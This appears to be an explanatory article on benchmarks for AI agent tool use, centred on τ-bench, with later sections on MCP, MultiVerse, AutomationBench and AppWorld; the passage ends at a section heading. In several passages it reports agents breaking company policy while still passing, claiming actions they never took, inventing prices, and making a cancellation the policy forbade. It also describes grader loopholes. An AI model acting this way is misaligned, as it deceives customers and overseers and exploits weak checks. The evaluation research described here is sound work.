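# How well AI agents use tools and plan: benchmarks, progress and the gap with human performance

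## What an AI agent is and how it is tested

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, receive the results and act again. The model itself only turns text (and, in many current models, images) into more text, so a program around it carries out actions such as looking up a flight or issuing a refund. The program scans the model's output for requests in an agreed format, runs the function that each request names and returns the result to the model. Agents now write software, answer customers, search the web for research reports and operate desktop programs by mouse and keyboard. Researchers measure how well they do so with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a starting situation and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

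### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a version of the loop simple enough to follow by hand. Its agent used Wikipedia to answer questions and had three tools. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of the entity's page, or suggested similar pages if none existed. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser. `finish[answer]` submitted an answer and ended the attempt.

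Suppose a model must find out which of two magazines began publication first. Its input contains the question and a description of the three tools. The model writes a line of reasoning (it needs both founding dates), then a tool call, `search` with the name of the first magazine, and stops generating. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the resulting sentences to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input at every step. The model runs again on this longer text, which now includes the year 1844. It calls `search` for the second magazine, the program adds a passage with the year 1989, and the model calls `finish` with the name of the older magazine. The model stores nothing between rounds, so its only memory of the task is the text in its context.

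At step t, the agent chooses its action aₜ based on the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an earlier action. Yao and colleagues also count the lines of reasoning as actions, although these don't change the outside world and only add to the context the agent uses to choose its next action.

Tool calls today usually have a stricter form. One test item in *BFCL*, part of the public Inspect Evals collection of AI tests, gives the model a function named `calc_binomial_probability` with a one-line description and three required parameters: the number of trials n, the number of successes k and the probability of success p. The user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the probability of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The correct call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model has to produce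 the function's name and convert the user's "60%" to 0.6, but it doesn't have to calculate the answer.

The loop also needs a way to end. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents operate a real desktop system, an agent ends an attempt by choosing DONE or FAIL, or is cut off after a maximum number of steps (fifteen in the paper's experiments). Some of the tasks are impossible, and an agent earns credit on those only by choosing FAIL.

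### Harness, trajectory and state

The program around the model is the harness. It supplies the prompt, the tools, the memory and limits such as the step cap. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who tests "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) accordingly lists its results by pair; on one benchmark it covers 23 runs that combine two harnesses with fourteen models. The harness is no small part of the pair. In an account of its own coding agents, which work for hours at a stretch, Anthropic reports that harness design has a substantial effect on how well they do. A score published under a model's name alone therefore leaves out part of what produced it. (Engineers also speak of an "evaluation harness", meaning the separate software that sets up the tasks, records the attempts and grades them.)

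Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Trajectories can be long. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of graders, the coding trajectories averaged 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about seven times the length of the research reports in that study.

The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, such as the rows in an airline's database or the files on a disk. Agents rarely have access to all of it, a limitation called partial observation. In OSWorld, the state is an entire virtual computer, but the agent receives only a screenshot, a text listing of the elements on the screen, or both. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses Thinkingbox, a test environment for business tasks such as refunds and insurance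 claims. Its state includes not only the company's records but also facts held by a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer and gives the agent those facts only when asked.

Because changes to the state persist, one attempt could spoil the next, so testers restore the starting state before each attempt. Xie and colleagues do this with snapshots of a virtual machine.

### What a single score mixes together

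When a customer asks for a refund on one item in an order, the agent must pick the refund tool from a list (Thinkingbox's five business domains have between 27 and 38 tools each) and fill in the right order number. It must also check that the item is eligible before paying anything out, notice if the refund call returns an error, and stop once the job is complete. An agent could be excellent at picking the tool and poor at knowing when to stop, but most benchmarks record only a single pass or fail. Li and colleagues write their rule as a product, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, where each c is one check and equals 1 or 0. Missing any one condition makes V zero, so V alone can't be used to tell which condition the agent missed.

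*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for web agents focus mainly on completion rates. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) chose not to score tool use in detail in *GAIA*, a set of questions for general assistants, because one agent may look up a fact that another has memorised.

To learn why agents fail, researchers have to read their trajectories. Yao and colleagues did this by hand for 50 wrong answers from their Wikipedia agent. A little under half came from faulty reasoning, including cases where the agent kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In just under a quarter, the search had returned nothing useful. Another 29% were correct answers that were marked wrong only because their wording did not exactly match the reference.

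*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) describes a method that falls between giving an attempt a single verdict and reading it in full. Test designers split each task into subgoals, each written as a plain sentence such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a language model checks them one at a time. This shows how far the agent got in a failed attempt. Scores also depend partly on chance, because model output varies from run to run. To separate occasional from dependable success, pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k measures whether all k succeed.

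### Four ways of grading

The method that takes the least computation compares the model's tool call with a reference call. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) parse the call into a syntax tree and compare the function name and arguments, so a difference in spacing is not an error, but p=60 instead of p=0.6 is. The method scales to thousands of functions because none of them has to be run. The leaderboard also tests whether a model can refrain from calling a function, which is listed as "relevance detection" in the testing toolkit EvalScope.

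However, a correct-looking call is weak evidence that the agent did the job. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may update a record before collecting a required confirmation, or send the customer an acceptable message while leaving the database unchanged. Matching a whole sequence of actions has a different problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected in *WebArena* that earlier web tests compared the text of an agent's actions with one reference sequence and so ignored other routes to the same goal.

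For programming tasks, the grader can run the agent's code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects. The grader applies the model's patch (its set of edits) to the code and then runs the project's own tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human programmers' fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that older functions still work. A patch that passes all of them counts as a solution, even if it looks nothing like the human one. But the tests check only the finished code, and only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so clumsy code can pass. A patch can also pass when the agent did something unsafe while producing it, which is one reason Peng and colleagues give for grading whole trajectories.

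An end-state check extends the idea beyond code. After the attempt, a script inspects the database, files or web pages and compares them with the required result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Such checks take work to write. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different evaluation functions for 369 tasks. In one task, the agent must delete Amazon's cookies, and the script checks the browser's cookie data to confirm they are gone.

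Because the agent may take any route to the required state, this method can miss mistakes made along the way. An agent that issues a refund without the customer's consent leaves the database in the same state as one that asked first. A script that checks only for the refund will also pass an agent that cancelled another customer's order in the process. Thinkingbox addresses the second problem by extracting the side effects of the whole attempt and rejecting extra changes as well as wrong or missing ones.

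Some tasks produce only an answer, so the grader compares it with the correct one instead. Each GAIA question has one short correct answer, and agents are told to leave out thousands separators and, normally, units, so that a near-exact match will work. For free-form replies, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to decide whether, say, "2h58min" and "2:58" mean the same thing. A matching answer does not show whether the agent found it or remembered it.

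Rubrics are lists of written criteria that a person or a language model applies to the output or the trajectory. They cover qualities that code assesses badly, such as the tone of a reply. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) uses code by default to check definite outcomes, and a model judge to assess natural-language reasoning and complex planning. *AgencyBench* (2026) similarly uses scripts to check tool execution and generated files, and model judges to rate things like the look of a game, partly from screenshots and recordings. On 50 tasks, the model judges agreed closely with four human experts, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

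The same may not hold for long records of tool use. Peng and colleagues compared the judgments of 18 models with human labels on 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. All but the weakest model did worse on coding trajectories than on research reports, and criteria about tool use and project rules were the hardest to judge. In one case, a user asked an agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent refused, but mentioned a hidden instruction it was supposed to keep secret. The criterion was about the hidden instruction, but the judge model passed the agent because it had protected the key.

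Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Two groups independently labelled the same material and agreed on 90.4% of it. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work, or about twelve minutes per label.

However well a judge reads a trajectory, it cannot check it against the environment if it receives nothing else. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons developers have begun to give judges their own tools. Many tests combine methods. Anthropic sketches a refund test with a database check, a list of required tool calls, a ten-turn limit and a rubric for empathy. Thinkingbox checks the end state in all 507 of its tasks and adds rubrics in 30.

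### A short history of agent tests

ReAct, in October 2022, produced its loop by prompting an existing model. In February 2023 Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide when to call a tool and with what arguments, keeping as training examples only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict. Toolformer was allowed only one call per input and could not feed one tool's output into another, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. Early function-calling tests of 2023, such as APIBench and API-Bank, also focused on calls to a given set of functions. The best-known test of this kind, the Berkeley leaderboard, was public by March 2024, when the programmer Willison (2024) linked to it in a blog post, *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*. It began with simple, parallel and multiple calls. Later versions added multi-turn tasks,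 web search and memory, according to the project's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

WebArena, an interactive test released in July 2023, gave agents working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. SWE-bench followed in October, but the first models tested on it each received one prompt with some retrieved files and returned one patch, so they were not acting as agents. GAIA came out that November and OSWorld in April 2024. In all four, the agent had its full instructions at the start and nobody to talk to. Two months after OSWorld, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated customer and a written company policy.

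## How τ-bench runs a conversation and grades it

τ-bench puts an agent in the job of a customer-service representative. The name stands for tool, agent and user: the agent talks with a customer, looks things up in a company's records, and changes those records when the company's rules allow it. Yao and colleagues built the benchmark at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents for other businesses. (Shunyu Yao, the first author, had also led the work on ReAct.)

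When they announced τ-bench, Yao and colleagues explained that Sierra's live agents had to collect information over several exchanges, follow company policy, and behave consistently across millions of conversations. According to Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen have reported τ-bench scores when releasing new models, and the benchmark now has an extended version called τ²-bench.

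### The records, the tools and the rules

The benchmark has two domains, retail and airline. The retail domain is a shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The agent there has fifteen tools, seven of which change the database (by returning an item, for example). The airline domain has 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent there has thirteen tools, six of which change the database. The researchers designed the tools, rules and tasks by hand, and used code written by GPT-4 to fill the databases with records.

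Neither the agent nor the customer can open the database directly. The agent reads and changes it only through tools such as `get_reservation_details`, which returns one booking, and `cancel_reservation`, which cancels one. Each tool is a short Python function that always gives the same result for the same call on the same data, so the randomness in a test comes from the language models.

The domain policy is a document in the agent's prompt. Suppose a customer has a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco instead. Under the policy, the agent can't modify a basic economy ticket, but it can cancel one within 24 hours of booking. The booking time in the database is 6 p.m. on 14 May, and the current time in the prompt is 3 p.m. on 15 May. Only 21 hours have passed, so the agent should refuse the change but offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. To work this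 out, it has to combine the two rules with the booking time and the current time.

The tools enforce some of the rules. For instance, a call returns an error if the payment method isn't on the customer's profile. The agent has to follow other rules without enforcement. The free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues compare this with the freedom agents have in real work. Leaving some rules unenforced also helps the test show whether the agent knows them, which would be hidden if the tools blocked every forbidden action.

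Formally, each task is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step on incomplete information. The state is s = (s_db, s_user), where s_db is the database and s_user is the customer's instruction and the conversation so far. At each step, the agent either calls a tool or sends the customer a message. Tool calls change s_db deterministically, while messages change s_user partly at random because a language model samples the customer's reply.

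### The simulated customer

In the original experiments, the model gpt-4-0613 played the customer. Its prompt contained an instruction describing who the customer was, what they wanted and what they would settle for. The agent does not receive this instruction and has to learn its contents by asking. The simulated customer receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so it cannot check a claim such as having cancelled a flight.

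Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to 0 and the customer's to 1. The customer may therefore word the same request differently or give the details in a different order each time a task is run. This variation lets them measure how dependably the agent succeeds when a task is repeated (pass^k). A conversation ends when the customer sends a stop marker. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting each tool call and each message to the customer.

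A simulated customer can also make mistakes that cause the agent to fail. To find out how often this happens, Yao and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the customer model in the airline domain and read 50 failed attempts for each. They blamed the customer for only 2% to 4% of the failures. But the same gpt-4o agent scored from 30.0% to 40.6% depending on how they prompted the customer. Some of that spread is probably chance, because the agent made only three attempts at each of 50 tasks. Still, a τ-bench score seems to depend somewhat on how the customer is simulated. The researchers later made gpt-4o the default customer model in the benchmark's software.

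### The reward, worked through one task

Once the conversation is over, a program computes the reward

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is either 0 or 1. The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct final database for that task. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every piece of information on a short list. Because the two are multiplied, an agent that fails on either gets nothing.

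In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who lives in postal code 80217. Her instructions are to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and must keep her messages very brief.

The difficulty is a rule in the retail policy: the agent may process a return or an exchange on a delivered order only once. Mei Davis therefore can't have both. The agent has to identify her, read the order, look up the other versions of the pet bed and the chair, and do the arithmetic. Returning the bottle would refund its price, $54.04, while exchanging the other two items would save $41.64. The return saves more, so the agent should tell her both sums, get her agreement and make a single change to the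 database. It does this by calling the tool `return_delivered_order_items` with three arguments: the order number, the bottle's ten-digit item number and the identifier of the credit card that will receive the refund.

The grader sets r_action to 1 if the final database matches the result of that call, and r_output to 1 if the strings "54.04" and "41.64" both appear in the agent's messages.

This leaves the agent a good deal of freedom. It can look up the order once or five times and word its messages however it likes. But it fails if it makes the exchange instead, returns the pet bed along with the bottle, or sends the refund to a different payment method. It also fails if it makes the right return but mentions only the $54.04, or if it tells her that the exchange would save "about $42", because the program checks for the exact characters.

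The string check can also be too lenient. An agent could swap the two sums, telling Mei Davis that the exchange would save $54.04 and the return $41.64, and still pass the check because both strings are present. It would lose the reward only if the mistake led her to choose the exchange.

Comparing databases works only if each task has a single correct end state. If an instruction left out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name one card in one attempt and a different card in the next. Two agents could then both behave correctly but leave different databases, and the grader would fail one of them. The instruction to Mei Davis prevents this kind of ambiguity. Her preference for the larger saving determines which request takes priority. She is also told to mention both requests together, which probably matters because the agent might otherwise complete the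 exchange before she brought up the water bottle.

To find the remaining gaps, Yao and colleagues ran a gpt-4-turbo agent on a first version of each instruction, read the trajectory and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. In retail, they ran every task more than 40 times and checked all those with zero or low success. This checking takes a lot of work, so they chose to have a small set of tasks and run each one repeatedly. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one agent may have introduced some bias. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks still have known faults in their grading or wording.

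For some tasks, the correct end state is an unchanged database. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which uses τ²-bench, divides the tasks into those where the agent must make a change and those where it must refuse a request the policy forbids. In the refusal tasks, an agent that refuses for the right reason gets the same r_action as one that never works out how to fulfil the request.

### What the reward misses

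Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward, like other end-state checks, doesn't show whether the agent got the confirmation that the policy requires. In the Mei Davis task, an agent would score 1 even if it worked out that the return saves more, processed it at once and told her both sums only afterwards.

The retail domain of τ²-bench has the same gap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that none of the domain's scoring criteria cover whether the agent verified the customer's identity before acting or whether a confirmation was valid. An audit of 1,368 retail attempts found three in which the agent modified the items in an order before updating the address, a sequence the rules forbid. All three got full reward because the end state was the same as if the agent had followed the correct order.

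In the airline domain of τ²-bench, 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct, according to work by Rabinovich and colleagues cited in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026).

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied a broader definition of corrupt success to the original τ-bench and found much higher rates. It counted a success as corrupt if GPT-5, acting as judge, found that the agent had broken the policy, misstated it, claimed to have done something it hadn't, given the customer wrong data, disregarded the customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. By this standard, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were more than three quarters of Mistral-Large-3's, which often made up prices and flight details. Mistral's retail score fell from 68% to 16%, putting it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking,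 which it had beaten on the ordinary reward. The researchers then read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and agreed with it on about 94% of them.

A single mistake of any size fails an attempt, so I would not read these figures as the share of customers harmed.

Some violations are also trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that in 128 of 140 attempts with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a Claude model had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The rules forbid this, but it's hard to see how it would leave a customer worse off. Misquoting a refund is more serious, but it doesn't affect the reward either unless the correct sum is one of the required strings.

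A language model judging the conversation instead can miss errors that a database comparison catches. Im ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench and scored them both ways. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancelled it anyway. The judge passed the conversation, which ended politely, but the database check failed it because the reservation should still have been there. Two human annotators labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed eleven such forbidden changes. The judge passed at least ten of the eleven, even with the policy document in its prompt. A stronger model passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all eleven but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had behaved correctly.

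In 2024, Yao and colleagues chose to grade agents by checking the final state of the database. That still looks reasonable for detecting wrong changes to the records, but it is a poor way to find out whether the agent told the truth or asked the user before making changes.

### First results

Yao and colleagues tested twelve models in 2024, with at least three attempts per task. OpenAI's gpt-4o did best, succeeding in 61.2% of retail attempts and 35.2% of airline attempts. Its predecessor, gpt-4-turbo, reached 57.7% and 32.4%. Claude 3 Opus was well behind gpt-4o in retail, at 44.2%, but almost level with it in airline, at 34.7%. Llama 3 70B did worst, succeeding in less than 15% of attempts in each domain.

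The strongest models scored lower in the airline domain than in retail, but a few weaker ones scored higher. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 31.6% in airline and 17.7% in retail. One possible reason is that some tasks call for a refusal, so an agent that changes nothing leaves the database correct. The small number of tasks may also contribute, since each airline task counts for two percentage points.

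The τ-bench paper also compares ways of building the agent. Most of the models could produce tool calls in a built-in structured format, and with the best models, agents using this format consistently beat ReAct-style agents, which wrote their actions as plain text. The plain-text agents did better when they wrote out their reasoning before each action. But giving the structured-format agent a "think" tool for the same purpose didn't help, perhaps because the models of the time hadn't been trained to reason that way.

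A retail conversation cost about 38 cents for the gpt-4o agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. Nearly 96% of the agent's cost was for input text, mainly the policy and the tool descriptions.

These scores are now out of date. Two models from 2025 had reached 56% on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page before the site paused its updates.

### Why gpt-4o failed in retail

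The researchers took one gpt-4o attempt at each of the 115 retail tasks and read the 40 that failed. Four failures came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which the researchers fixed, and the other 36 came from mistakes by the agent.

In twelve of these, the agent usually picked the right tool but filled in at least one argument incorrectly. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB. Only one lamp in the inventory fitted, and the agent picked a different one. The customer approved the choice without checking the lamp's features, so asking for confirmation didn't prevent the error. In another eight, the agent gave the customer wrong information or left some out, such as a tracking number the customer had asked for. A wrong price can also lead the customer to cancel or exchange something.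 These two groups make up about 55% of the failures.

Nine failures (25%) were wrong decisions, in which the agent misunderstood or overlooked a rule and made the wrong type of call. One customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The policy allows only one call to the exchange tool per order, so the agent must first list all the items to be exchanged. The agent exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the second. The customer had agreed to the first exchange but had no reason to know about the rule. Yao and colleagues argue that it's the agent's job to cope with customers like this, since real customers don't know company policy either.

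In the remaining seven (19%), the agent did only part of what the customer wanted. One customer needed the address corrected on all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. Success rates for gpt-4-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo fell as tasks required more changes to the database, which fits this pattern.

The sample is so small that one case more or less would shift a category by almost three percentage points, and it covers only one model in the easier domain. Still, it suggests that gpt-4o's main problem in retail was reasoning about the data it had retrieved. Weaker models invented identifiers more often. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo made 2.08 calls per task with a customer, product, order or item number that didn't exist, compared with 0.46 for gpt-4o.

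### Removing the policy

An agent can follow a rule without using the policy document if the rule matches common sense. To see how much the document contributed, Yao and colleagues deleted it from the agent's prompt and reran the tasks.

| Model and domain | With policy | Without policy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, retail | 61.2% | 56.8% | 4.4 |
| gpt-4o, airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | 22.4 |
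| gpt-3.5-turbo, retail | 20.0% | 14.5% | 5.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 |

In retail, gpt-4o did almost as well without the rules as with them. Yao and colleagues conclude that most of its successes came from using the tools intuitively, and that it may not have made full use of the rules. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules.

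The airline rules, by contrast, are hard to do without, because nobody can guess an airline's baggage allowance for each membership tier and cabin class. gpt-4o's success rate fell by about two thirds without the policy document, so it must have been using the document at least some of the time. gpt-3.5-turbo's success rate fell very little, which the researchers take as a sign that it couldn't process the airline's rules even when it had them. But its success rate was also already too low to fall much.

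The prompt text that contains the airline's rules also gives the current date and time. If removing the rules also removed the date and time, the agent could no longer tell whether a booking was less than 24 hours old, and part of the 22.4-point drop would reflect that missing fact rather than the missing rules.

The other complication is that the reward doesn't register whether an agent gets explicit confirmation before a return. An agent that has never seen the policy has no instruction to ask and may well stop asking, but this wouldn't lower its score. The 4.4-point loss in retail reflects only the rules that affect the final database or the required information, and gpt-4o's conduct toward customers may have changed a good deal more.

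## Finding, choosing and calling tools

A τ-bench agent's prompt lists all of its thirteen or fifteen tools, and gpt-4o usually picked the right one. An agent connected to a company's mail, calendar, sales records and payment system may have hundreds of tools, with no indication of which ones a request requires. It has to decide whether any tool will help, find the right one, fill in the arguments, pass results from one call to the next, and avoid changing anything else.

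### Deciding whether a tool will help

The Berkeley leaderboard tests whether a model avoids calling a function when none of those available is relevant to the request. If a user asks about the weather and the only available function computes binomial probabilities, the model should not call it. This "irrelevance" category makes up 10% of the overall score in version 4 of the leaderboard, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open model. Multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks make up 70%.

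Recognising that no tool will help is harder when the tools look relevant. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asks her agent to answer her husband's email and arrange a different time for that evening's family dinner. The agent can search her mail, calendar and messages, but her preferred time isn't in any of them, so it has to ask her.

Yang and colleagues wrote 100 tasks of this kind and ran twelve models on them three times in each of five harnesses. In 29.5% of the attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts in which the user replied. The few successes without consultation usually occurred because a default choice happened to match the right answer. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7%. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol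 made more than 150 tool calls in one harness searching for something only the user knew, but asked the user when run in a simpler harness.

These tasks are designed to catch agents that don't ask for missing information, so the 29.5% doesn't show how often agents fail to ask in ordinary use. But the failures are harder to excuse because the prompt included an instruction to ask for anything the agents couldn't find in the apps. *ShortcutsBench* (2024) had already reported that agents were poor at recognising when they needed to request missing input.

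### Finding the right tool

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in late 2024. The developer of a service writes an MCP server, a program that lists the service's tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments. The harness connects to the server, requests the list and adds it to the model's context. When the model writes a tool call, the harness forwards it to the server, which runs it and returns the result. One server can work with any harness that supports MCP, so a user can connect a dozen services without writing code, but each service adds to the list of tools the model must choose from.

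*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests that choice on real servers. It has 1,000 tasks across 36 servers and 220 tools, and every task includes distractors, which are plausible-looking tools that the task doesn't need. An earlier test, *MCPMark* (2025), used MCP servers for software such as the database PostgreSQL. In September 2025, GPT-5, which is now several generations old, succeeded in 42.0% of attempts on one of its sets of tasks, with about 22 tool calls per task.

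A test on live services is realistic but hard to repeat exactly, because the data behind the tools can change between attempts. MultiVerse therefore uses simulations of 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, rebuilt from their documentation, with 809 tools in all. In a typical task, the agent has about 150 tools available, some from services the task doesn't require, and the reference solution takes 17 calls.

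The best combination of model and harness, GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached 52.4%. These tasks were selected to be hard, since Yang and colleagues accepted a task only if a strong reference model had failed it without help. The harness made almost no difference on average, but it mattered for particular models. On tasks that require asking the user a question, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate was 10.3 points higher in OpenHands than in a bare loop, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 10.7 points lower.

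A low score on such a test could mean that agents can't find the tools or that they misuse the ones they find. Shepard and Salimans (2026) separated these two problems in *AutomationBench*. They work at Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications, and their benchmark simulates a business with 47 applications. The applications have about 500 endpoints in total. An endpoint is an address at which an application accepts one kind of request, such as "change this meeting's title". Instead of a list of endpoints, the agent gets a `search` tool, which matches keywords against the documentation and returns five candidates, and an `execute` tool, which sends whatever request the agent writes.

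Shepard and Salimans also built a version with Zapier's own tools, which are easier to use than the raw endpoints. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% of tasks with the endpoints and 12.8% with Zapier's tools. When the researchers gave it only the tools each task needed, so that it had nothing to search for, it completed 14.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, completed 1.5%, 2.0% and 3.8% in the same three setups.

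Giving agents the right tools therefore helped only a little. A hint sheet, which Shepard and Salimans wrote to confirm that the tasks were solvable, helped a great deal. It told the agent which endpoints to call and gave clues about the arguments, but not their values. With the hints, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. The two experiments may not have used exactly the same tasks, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. In 2024, *ShortcutsBench* had found that choosing the function was the main bottleneck for agents built on the best models. For the models of early 2026, the main problem seems to have been knowing what to do with the functions.

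### Filling in arguments and chaining calls

Some arguments are hard to fill in because of their format. One Salesforce tool in MultiVerse takes up to 30 parameters, and a Google Slides tool has 84 possible fields, some nested seven levels deep. Often, though, the format is simple and the right value is hard to find. In the Berkeley leaderboard's question about the weighted die, the user's message contains all three numbers, but in office work the agent usually has to find the value in a record, and there may be several similar records.

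Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. A colleague writes that the company has just closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal" and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. The sales database contains a "Platform Deal" for each of three customers with similar names:

| Customer | Value of the deal |
|---|---|
| Meridian Corp | €120,000 |
| Meridian Solutions | $150,000 |
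| Meridian Corporation | $95,000 |

Suppose the agent marks the third deal as won. It has used the right function, the identifier belongs to a real deal, and the database accepts the change. A grader that checks only whether the call is well formed would pass it.

A grader that compares the call with a reference call would catch this mistake, because the identifiers differ, but this kind of grading can misjudge other attempts. If the agent marks both the first deal and, wrongly, the third as won, a grader that checks only whether the reference call was made will pass the attempt. If the agent marks the third deal, notices the error, restores the record and then marks the first, a grader that requires the exact reference sequence will fail it, although the records are now right.

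An end-state check handles the second case easily, but whether it handles the first depends on what it inspects. Three of Zapier's six checks for this task require that the right deal has the status "Closed Won" and that two teams have received an email with the correct details. The other three forbid notices to three wrong teams. None of the six checks covers the other two Meridian deals, so an agent that marked all three Meridian deals as won and sent the right emails would pass.

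Shepard and Salimans better check that the agent leaves similar items unchanged in another task, in which a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event and the agent must add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the less important one. Six of the task's eleven checks are for things that must not happen. Three of these require other Zoom meetings, at other times or already rescheduled, to keep their titles.

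The Meridian task also shows how calls depend on each other. The email must give the deal's value in dollars, so the agent needs an exchange rate. The spreadsheet has an outdated rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, so the correct value is €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. A second spreadsheet has an old entry for the customer's tier (Mid-Market) and a new one (Enterprise). The tier determines which team gets the notice, under a policy that the agent has to find in an email. The policy also requires a second notice if the customer has an urgent support case open, and the case is filed under the customer's parent company. If the agent reads the old tier, the notice will go to the wrong team even if every later call is valid.

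### Changes nobody asked for

A list of forbidden changes is only as good as its author's imagination. The alternative is to compare the whole state before and after the attempt. Let R be the set of changes the user requested and Δ the set of changes the agent actually made. A correct attempt satisfies two conditions:

- R ⊆ Δ (the agent made every requested change)
- Δ ⊆ R (it made no others)

In computer science, a postcondition is what must be true after an action, and a frame condition is what the action must leave unchanged. The agent that marked all three Meridian deals as won met the postcondition but violated the frame condition. τ-bench's database comparison tests both.

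AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, applies the same idea to personal errands. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. The agent operates them by writing code that calls their functions. AppWorld has 457 functions and 750 tasks, according to *TabAgent* (2026), and the tasks come in groups of three variants on one scenario.

In one task, described by Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, the agent must send Venmo payment requests to colleagues who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The correct solution creates three requests. AppWorld's tests check which tables in the database have changed, whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request, and whether each new request matches what that colleague owes. An agent that requested the right sums but also deleted an old request would fail. The tests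 do have gaps, as Abrich found by repeating the last change of a correct run: in two of the sixteen scenarios audited, they accepted the duplicate. (Thinkingbox, by Li and colleagues, does check for duplicates.)

Like τ-bench's reward, these tests don't measure whether the agent asked before it acted. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing AppWorld's tasks so that the agent needs a detail, a new instruction or approval from the user. For example, the agent may need to ask which of two shirts to return, what to do when the size the user wants is out of stock, or whether to go ahead when a price has gone up.

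A language model plays the user, using a list of questions and answers. Before replying, it must identify which item on the list matches the agent's question, which leaves a record that a program can check. The benchmark can therefore fail an agent that made the right purchase without permission.

The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 48.6% of the 516 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 41.8%, rising to 78.1% when Chen and colleagues gave it the user's information at the start. Well over half of GPT-5.5's failures therefore seem to come from having to talk to the user, and the rest from the apps.

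### Tools that only the documents mention

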